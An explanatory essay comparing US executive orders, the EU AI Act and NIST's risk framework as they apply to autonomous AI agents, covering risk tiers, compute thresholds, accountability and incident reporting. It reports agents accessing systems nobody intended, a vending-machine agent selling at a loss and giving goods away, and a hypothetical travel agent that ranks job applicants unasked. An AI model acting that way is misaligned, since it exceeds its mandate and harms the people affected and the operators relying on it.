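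According to GovTech, Trump also gave the White House 60 days to rewrite the two budget-office memos, which set rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. The replacements came out in April 2025 and kept more of the originals than the talk of purging had suggested. They press agencies to adopt AI faster, but agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and keep people able to intervene. These rules apply to a federal department that wants an agent to decide who receives a benefit, but no executive order imposes the same duties on a private insurer that uses that agent to decide claims.

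Another Trump order from July 2025 uses the government's buying power to bar agencies from using AI models with what the White House considers ideological bias. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has to adjust its product or offer a different version. A president could also use that buying power to demand limits on agents, such as a log of every action or an approval step before payments, but Trump's order concerns a model's political slant.

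### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

By late 2025, state legislatures had gone further than Congress in regulating AI. On 11 December, Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime."

Trump couldn't cancel those laws himself. A federal statute or a valid federal regulation can override a state law, and a court can strike one down, but an executive order alone can do neither. He therefore gave officials several indirect ways to put pressure on the states:

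- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.
- The communications and consumer-protection regulators were to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a national law for Congress, which would leave the states some subjects, such as child safety.

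The draft came in March 2026 as a legislative framework. It would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. It remained a proposal in July, and Congress was still debating how to regulate AI in September.

Several states continued to regulate AI despite Trump's order. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect three weeks after he signed it, and New York's governor signed a similar law before the end of December. The White House has a fair complaint about differing laws, since a developer with one model for the whole country may have to comply with fifty different state laws. But the state laws contain some of the few enforceable duties in the United States that apply directly to developers of advanced models. Removing them before Congress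 has agreed on a replacement would leave those developers with fewer duties.

### The June 2026 order: early access by consent

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity. AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws that the government wanted defenders to have those models before attackers did. Much of the order directs agencies to protect their own networks, and the third section deals with new models.

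Under that section, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, sets the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". He must consult other officials but makes the final decision. Officials can share results with the developer "as appropriate".

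The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and software companies on 1 October. In August it asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. The developer gives the government access from 1 September. On 1 October the banks and software companies, which the developer and the government have chosen together, start using the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. Everyone else gets it later, on a date the developer sets.

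The 30 days in this example are a maximum. A developer that allowed only two days would still comply with the order, and one that never asked whether its model was covered would break no rule. The period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", and the public release can come weeks or months later. This gives defenders useful time to repair flaws before the model is available to the public.

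There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and the questions might show attackers which weaknesses worry the NSA most. But secrecy also means that outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible, and a small developer can't tell in advance whether its model is likely to cross it.

The June order goes further than Biden's 2023 order by letting officials test models themselves. Under Biden's order, the government received companies' accounts of their own tests. But those reports were compulsory, so they covered developers who would not have volunteered them.

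#### The clearinghouse

Trump also gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other officials. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

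AI has made this coordination more necessary. If ten companies use their models to look for flaws in the same widely used program, the volunteers who maintain it may receive ten reports of the same flaw, along with false alarms. The sequence of repairs also matters, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are often slow to install patches, and the executive order names all three as organisations that agencies should help to get AI security tools.

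The clearinghouse protects the systems that an agent might enter but places no limits on the agent itself. A hospital that has fixed a flaw is safer from both a criminal's agent and a lawful one that acts in ways its operator did not intend.

#### No compulsory licence

Trump ruled out a licensing system, under which a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The third section of his order ends with a clause that prevents anything in the section from authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

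Legally, the clause only tells officials and courts how to read that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order. In practice, though, an official in this administration who wanted to block a release couldn't use the June order to do it. Even if the NSA found that a model was better at breaking into networks than anything it had tested, the developer could still release it the next day.

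The White House defends this choice by arguing that regulation would slow American companies and that government should be a partner to innovators. It says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The argument has some merit, since a licence can favour large companies that can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits. But the developers whose participation matters most have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme. A careful company that takes part loses some time and secrecy, while a reckless competitor can skip the process and release first.

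#### Prosecuting people who use AI to break in

The order directs prosecutors to prioritise cases of AI-enabled intrusion under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It creates no new crime, since using an AI agent to break into a bank was already illegal under those laws. Prioritising these cases may deter criminals, but the laws generally depend on what a person intended, so they are poorly suited to cases where an agent enters a system nobody meant it to enter.

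#### Who has taken part

The government has kept the framework confidential, which makes it hard to establish who has joined. On 9 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argue that people should know the framework's standards and structure, that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules.

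The letter also warns that early access gives the government power to deny or restrict public access to a model, but the June order grants no such power. The government could still apply informal pressure, since a developer with large federal contracts might hesitate to release a model over the NSA's objections. If the framework stays confidential, outsiders may never learn whether this has happened.

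The best public evidence of which developers might take part in the June framework is their separate testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 but kept the testing. While the White House was drafting the June order, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. At least five major developers had therefore agreed to some government testing before the order was issued, which makes their participation in the framework plausible but doesn't establish it.

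### The September order and the Accord

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage but gave no agency new powers over AI developers. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord that Trump signed with six companies on the same day has more to do with safety. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes its four layers of control:

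1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
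4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers the case that the June order leaves out, in which an agent breaks into someone's system with no criminal directing it. Several signatories had disclosed incidents of this kind in the preceding months. The commitment also covers training, so it applies to models that nobody outside the company has used yet. No executive order addresses the behaviour of autonomous systems as directly.

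The later layers resemble those in banking, where risk managers check the traders, auditors check the risk managers, and both report to the board. The arrangement is sensible because the people who build a model may be under pressure to release it and slow to see its faults. But banks also have a regulator who can examine their books and impose penalties. Under the Accord, a company picks its own auditor, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The terms that he and Free Press Journal report do not require a company to publish an auditor's findings or hold back a model that fails.

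#### A first step or a substitute for law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu. The text gives this view some support. It states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Congress could base a law on frontier models on four layers that the main developers have already accepted. Companies already paying for outside audits would also have less reason to fight a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

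Voluntary promises have led to a legal duty before. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including internal and external testing before release. Three months later Biden signed the 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report test results. That duty ended when the order was revoked.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, instead presented the Accord as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Basu describes the result as industry self-regulation,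 formalised as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

The current arrangement is better described as self-policing, because the Accord has no penalties and the president who signed it has resisted new AI rules. The Accord may still have some legal effect, since a broken public promise can support a claim that a company deceived consumers. Such a case would be uncertain, because the parties could dispute what counts as "robust" controls or "unintended" access.

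### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate the administration's approach to AI (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

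Coordination is needed because the June order alone divides its work among the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and several White House offices, and a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its agent may not know whom to call first. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead also fits the shift from safety towards security that the Congressional Research Service saw in Trump's earlier orders.

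Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Some of those groups may ask the task force for binding rules on agents. It could recommend such rules, but its members, like Truman's Secretary of Commerce in 1952, would need a statute to impose them on a company.

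## Risk: how each instrument decides which systems need controls

The three instruments use different tests to decide which systems need controls, so the same agent can look harmless under one and dangerous under another. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. In his 2023 executive order, Biden also singled out models by capability, with the amount of computation in their training as a proxy. NIST leaves the judgement to each organisation.

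### The AI Act's tiers

The Act has four levels of risk for AI systems:

- Prohibited: nine practices that the EU considers a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them, and they include harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk: uses that the Act allows only with controls, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams.
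- Transparency: systems that deal with people or generate content, where people must be able to tell that AI is involved.
- Minimal or no risk: everything else, such as a spam filter, for which the Act requires next to nothing.

The levels can overlap. A recruitment agent that interviews applicants by chat is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to an AI system.

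The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when EU law already requires an outside body to check a product, such as a surgical robot, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. The second is when the AI's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

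A system that works in one of these areas is high-risk only if its particular use is on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, classify an agent that judges whether a person can repay a loan as high-risk, but not one that judges whether a company can, even if it also checks the finances of an owner who is backing the loan. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

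The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight areas. Adding a ninth area, such as one for agents that move money or log in to other people's computers, would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

A provider can also argue that a system on the list has too little influence to need controls. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. Providers themselves decide whether their systems qualify, under the supervision of national authorities.

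Providers of agents will find this exemption hard to use. Under the draft, the European Commission would assess linked components together when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A developer therefore couldn't split a recruitment agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler and call each one harmless. Another passage seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. The final version should clarify which the Commission means.

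Autonomy plays almost no part in the Annex III test. According to the European Commission, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system, although it can help a provider show that a task is minor enough for the exemption. A provider therefore can't take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk tier just by adding a human reviewer. Removing human review doesn't change a system's tier either. The furniture maker's invoice agent stayed in the same tier when the company stopped having a clerk approve each payment, even though the change made the agent more dangerous.

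Nannini and colleagues surveyed common types of agent and concluded that their legal position depends on the domain they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. The results can look odd to a security engineer, because an agent that ranks CVs is high-risk, while mainly transparency duties apply under the Act to one that writes code, runs it and changes a company's cloud infrastructure. The EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of products may also apply to the coding agent.

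### Capability and training compute

The Act judges whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk by the model's capabilities or impact, not by what any particular customer does with it. Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model poses systemic risk if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

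The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. Developers can estimate it before training starts with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

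For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, and explain how it calculated the figure. But the model would have been well below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the 2023 US order required reports. A model with the same number of parameters would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach that level.

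The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the EU's presumption wouldn't apply.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe a second method, based on hardware, in which a developer multiplies the hours its chips ran by how fast they worked. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each method. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb. Another, with only 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours and took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed.

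The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. It generally treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Of these two models, only the one with fewer parameters is above the threshold. The threshold is a guide, and a model that can do only a narrow task may exceed it without counting as general-purpose.

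#### The American thresholds

The 2023 order combined compute with a description of danger. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at dangerous tasks or easy to modify for them, even if safeguards stopped users from reaching those abilities. Because nobody could measure all this reliably in 2023, Biden used 10²⁶ FLOP as the reporting threshold until the Commerce Department set its own conditions.

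For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. A specialised model need not be large to help design a pathogen. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take nearly twelve days to train a model at the general threshold.

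Under the June 2026 order, officials identify "covered frontier models" by a classified test of cyber capability instead of by compute. The test measures the danger more directly, but officials can't run it until a model exists.

#### What compute misses

Training compute is a convenient test because a developer knows the figure in advance and an authority can check it against records of chips and electricity. It is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Much of what makes an agent effective also comes after training, when someone connects the model to a browser and a payment account and lets it work longer on each problem, which hardly changes the training total.

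The European Commission can change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate individual models below the threshold. The first four criteria for designation in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used to train the model, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules with their explanatory recitals, lists others, including the number of business and end users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and its access to tools.

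The European Commission can treat autonomy or tool use as "decisive", so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that can work alone for days with a browser and a command line could face the same duties as a much larger one. The best-known agents of 2026 almost certainly run on models above the training-compute threshold, so this power matters most for smaller models, including those that anyone can download. The Commission must first notice the model and decide to act, and the provider can later ask for a reassessment.

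### Risk as the organisation judges it

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose the furniture maker buys an agent to book business trips. One booking in 50 has the wrong date, which costs €300 to fix. One in 20,000 goes to a fraudulent website and costs €40,000. Multiplying likelihood by cost gives €6 per booking for wrong dates and €2 for fraud, so wrong dates are the larger risk by that measure. A company that couldn't survive losing €40,000 might still reasonably deal with fraud first.

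NIST doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each company has to choose its own. The company also has to estimate the risk of its system, and it can mostly just guess how likely an agent is to be tricked by a website that doesn't exist yet.

The framework's four functions organise this work. For the travel agent, they could look like this:

- Govern: the company puts someone in charge of the agent and decides who can approve new uses of it.
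- Map: it records what the agent is for, which accounts it can reach, and who could be harmed, including people outside the company.
- Measure: it tries the agent on 200 past trips and some fake booking sites, then tracks errors once staff start using it.
- Manage: it decides which risks to fix, which to accept, and when to switch the agent off.

NIST applies Govern to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and the other three functions to particular systems at particular stages. The furniture maker can therefore write its approval rule once, but it should map the risks again whenever the agent gets a new job.

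A *profile* adapts the functions to a specific setting, based on what NIST calls the user's "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources". A hospital and a hotel could write different profiles for the same agent. An organisation can also describe its current practice in one profile and its target in another, then work to close the gap. NIST's generative AI companion is a cross-industry profile, and the planned guide for critical infrastructure will be another profile, but neither is specifically about agents.

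Some software vendors' blogs describe a version 2.0 of the AI RMF, but NIST's pages show no such version, and in August 2026 NIST still listed the revision as "in progress". Organisations that claim to follow version 2.0 are probably following a vendor's interpretation.

Judging risk in context has an advantage for agents, because the furniture maker knows which passwords its agent has. But a company has less reason to worry about harm to other people than about harm to itself. If an agent wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the company may never find out, and the applicant suffers most of the harm.

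### One agent, two uses

Suppose the travel agent runs on the 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example. It can read email, search the web, fill in forms and pay with a company card. The furniture maker could also buy a version of the same software that screens job applicants.

| Test | Booking business travel | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, by use | Transparency duties at most | High-risk, with controls from December 2027 |
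| AI Act, by model | Systemic-risk duties for the model's provider | The same |
| 2023 order, by compute | No report, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
| June 2026 order, by cyber test | Voluntary early access if the model is "covered" | The same |
| AI RMF, by context | The company decides | The company decides, probably more cautiously |

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment. The European Commission considers the agent high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it doesn't make the final decision. Scoring people on their suitability for a job is also profiling, which rules out the exemption for minor tasks.

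Whether the Act ranks the two uses correctly depends on which harm is considered. Screening affects people's livelihoods, and a biased agent could reject hundreds of applicants before anyone noticed. But the screening agent needs little access, because it only reads CVs and writes a list. The Act sets lighter duties for the travel-booking agent, which needs a payment card, an inbox and the open web and is therefore more likely to damage someone else's computer system or send money to a criminal.

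### When the agent drifts from one use to the other

Suppose the company has only the travel version, and a busy manager gives it 80 CVs and asks for the best five. The legal result depends largely on how the provider described its product.

According to the European Commission, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An agent advertised for "any office task" is therefore probably high-risk from the start. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't exclude that use if the advertisements show the agent reading CVs.

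If the provider sold the agent only for travel and said so everywhere, the agent is not high-risk when it goes on sale. The furniture maker may then take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 can impose them on a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether using the agent on 80 CVs for one afternoon changes its intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

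An agent can also move into a high-risk use without being asked to. Suppose the manager tells it to arrange travel for twelve applicants on a budget of €2,000, which covers only five trips. The agent finds the CVs in the manager's inbox, ranks the applicants and books tickets for the top five. Nobody gave the agent a new purpose, because the ranking was a step in the travel task. But seven people have lost an interview because of an AI system's assessment, which is the kind of harm that point 4(a) is meant to control.

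Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This strict standard doesn't help the seven applicants, because it applies only to agents already in the high-risk tier.

### Whether tiers based on use suit agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents do not fit the Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk profile, which would let its provider classify it before selling it. An agent that adapts to whatever its user needs is hard to classify in advance. The paper adds that it is unsettled whether authorities must accept the provider's description of an agent or can consider how people use it. Some agents with serious effects could therefore escape the Act's main duties.

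Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list selling snacks as a high-risk use, even when an autonomous agent does it. In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

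A defender of the Act could reply that a vending machine is low-risk and that the losses were trivial, as the tiers would predict. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the losses were trivial but are more concerned about how the agent failed. It was competent at some tasks and unpredictable at others. The same pattern would matter more in an agent with access to a company's bank account, but the tier would change only if the agent's use changed.

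Defenders of use-based tiers have a good general argument, since people deserve the same protection from a biased ranking whatever software produced it. The draft guidelines also address much of the drift problem, because a provider can't sell an agent for every use and then claim it intended none in particular. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves say the guidelines provide "much-needed clarity".

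Under the EU AI Act, foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. Such misuse means uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must take it into account when they manage risks, but the European Commission points out that the intended purpose decides the tier, and misuse is by definition outside that purpose. If a provider has clearly limited its agent to travel, the agent does not become high-risk because some customers will predictably use it to rank applicants.

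The draft guidelines may also encourage providers to write better exclusions without building safer agents. A provider can easily remove recruitment from its advertisements, examples and contracts while leaving the software just as able to read CVs. A technical block on the task would protect applicants better, but the draft focuses on what providers say about their products.

The travel agent's main dangers come from its card, its inbox and its access to the web, so even a perfect test of intended use would miss them. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Legislators could use the same information to define a tier that requires controls for any agent that can spend money or log in to outside systems, whatever its purpose. This tier would also cover many harmless assistants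 that buy train tickets, so it would need a minimum threshold, such as how much an agent can spend without approval.

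## Accountability: who answers for what an autonomous system does

A person or company is accountable for what an agent does if a rule names them in advance and requires them to keep evidence of what happened, explain it, correct it, and face consequences if they don't. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is only part of this, because an insurer can pay a claim without anyone finding out why the agent went wrong. Transparency is narrower still, since a company can publish a report on its agent's failures without having to fix them.

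Of the three instruments, only the AI Act creates this kind of accountability for companies. Most of it applies to high-risk systems, whose rules begin in December 2027.

### From the model developer to the job applicant

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, a software company builds a recruitment agent on it, and a furniture maker uses the agent to shortlist carpenters. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so nearly all of its duties will apply to at least one of the three.

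The model developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also tell the software company enough about the model's abilities and limits for the company to meet its own duties. Free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model's tests and safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

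The software company, as the agent's provider, has the most obligations. It must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, design the agent to record its activity automatically, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also monitor the agent after selling it, and correct or withdraw the agent if it breaks the rules.

Under Article 26, the furniture maker, as the deployer, must:

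- use the agent according to the software company's instructions
- put competent people with enough authority in charge of overseeing it
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the agent
- stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights

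A rejected carpenter can ask the furniture maker to explain the agent's role and the main reasons for the decision. She can also complain to a national authority. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act gives her no right to sue. She would have to sue under another law, such as one against discrimination.

The chain of accountability works only if the companies in it share information. The model developer knows the model best, the furniture maker knows the job and the applicants, and the software company depends on both. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto customers who had little practical control over the product.

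Article 26 could allow the same thing in Europe. The furniture maker has to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so its monitoring will be less thorough if those instructions lack detail. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the duty to follow instructions clearly covers complex oversight measures. For example, the software company could design an approval screen that the furniture maker never switches on.

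Some firms in the chain have hardly any duties under the Act. For example, if the agent looks up applicants in an outside database of trade certificates, the firm that runs the database is normally neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies on a written contract between that firm and the software company, and the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

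### Who certifies the agent

Before selling the recruitment agent, the software company must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The company does this itself, as providers do for most uses in Annex III, and doesn't need an authority's approval before selling the agent. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the agent as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the agent in an EU database.

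An outside body must take part in some assessments, mainly for biometric systems whose provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards and for products such as surgical robots that already need independent testing. A significant change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original one.

Self-assessment is common in European product law and works fairly well for a product like a kettle, because the manufacturer can measure whether it overheats. An agent's provider has to make more judgements, starting with whether the rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time, and the Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some of the difficult cases, so the share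 is probably lower now.

The declaration at least identifies who is responsible. If the agent turns out to reject every applicant over 50, the software company can't claim that checking was someone else's job, because it signed a document accepting responsibility for the agent's compliance.

### When another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or significantly changes it. The same happens if it changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A recruitment consultancy that sells the software company's agent under its own brand therefore becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the agent.

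The original provider then has to help the new one. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Omnibus defines this help as sharing technical documentation, disclosing the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

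This exception could be harsh on the furniture maker if it regularly used its travel agent to rank job applicants and so became a provider. It would have to write technical documentation for software it didn't build, and if the seller had clearly ruled out that use, it would owe the furniture maker no help. The rule gives companies a strong reason not to repurpose agents, but it does little to protect applicants if a company does so anyway, because the new provider can't explain how the agent works.

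A separate test applies to companies that modify a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the threshold would be:

(3.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the software company trains that model further on 500 million tokens of job advertisements and CVs. By the same rule of thumb, this takes:

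6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

The software company would need ten thousand times as much compute to reach the threshold. It remains the provider of the agent, and the original developer remains the provider of the model. If a company can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

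Because the threshold is high, thousands of small firms do not have to document a model they barely changed. But a small amount of further training can weaken a model's safeguards. A company that weakens them this way takes on no duties as a model provider, and the original developer may not know.

### Reporting serious incidents

For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did. The latest deadlines, counted from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident, are:

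- 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

If the furniture maker discovers the incident first, it must immediately tell the software company and then the authorities. The software company must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the agent in a way that could hide the cause.

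Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of systemic-risk models, who must report to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

With agents, the harm may come from a combination of the model, a tool and the way a customer set them up. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a causal link may be hard to establish, especially when each company holds part of the evidence. The Act reduces this problem by requiring a report once a link is reasonably likely and by letting the provider send an incomplete first report. But a company that looks only at its own logs may conclude in good faith that its component worked.

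Gardhouse and colleagues also found no specific requirement for system providers to report the results of their investigations, although signatories to the Code of Practice have more structured duties. A national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, whereas the Commission can decide whether to act on a report about a model.

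### Who pays for the harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so victims need another route to compensation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. People who want to sue a company for negligence over AI still have to rely on national law.

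The EU revised its Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that providers of agents must follow. The revision applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

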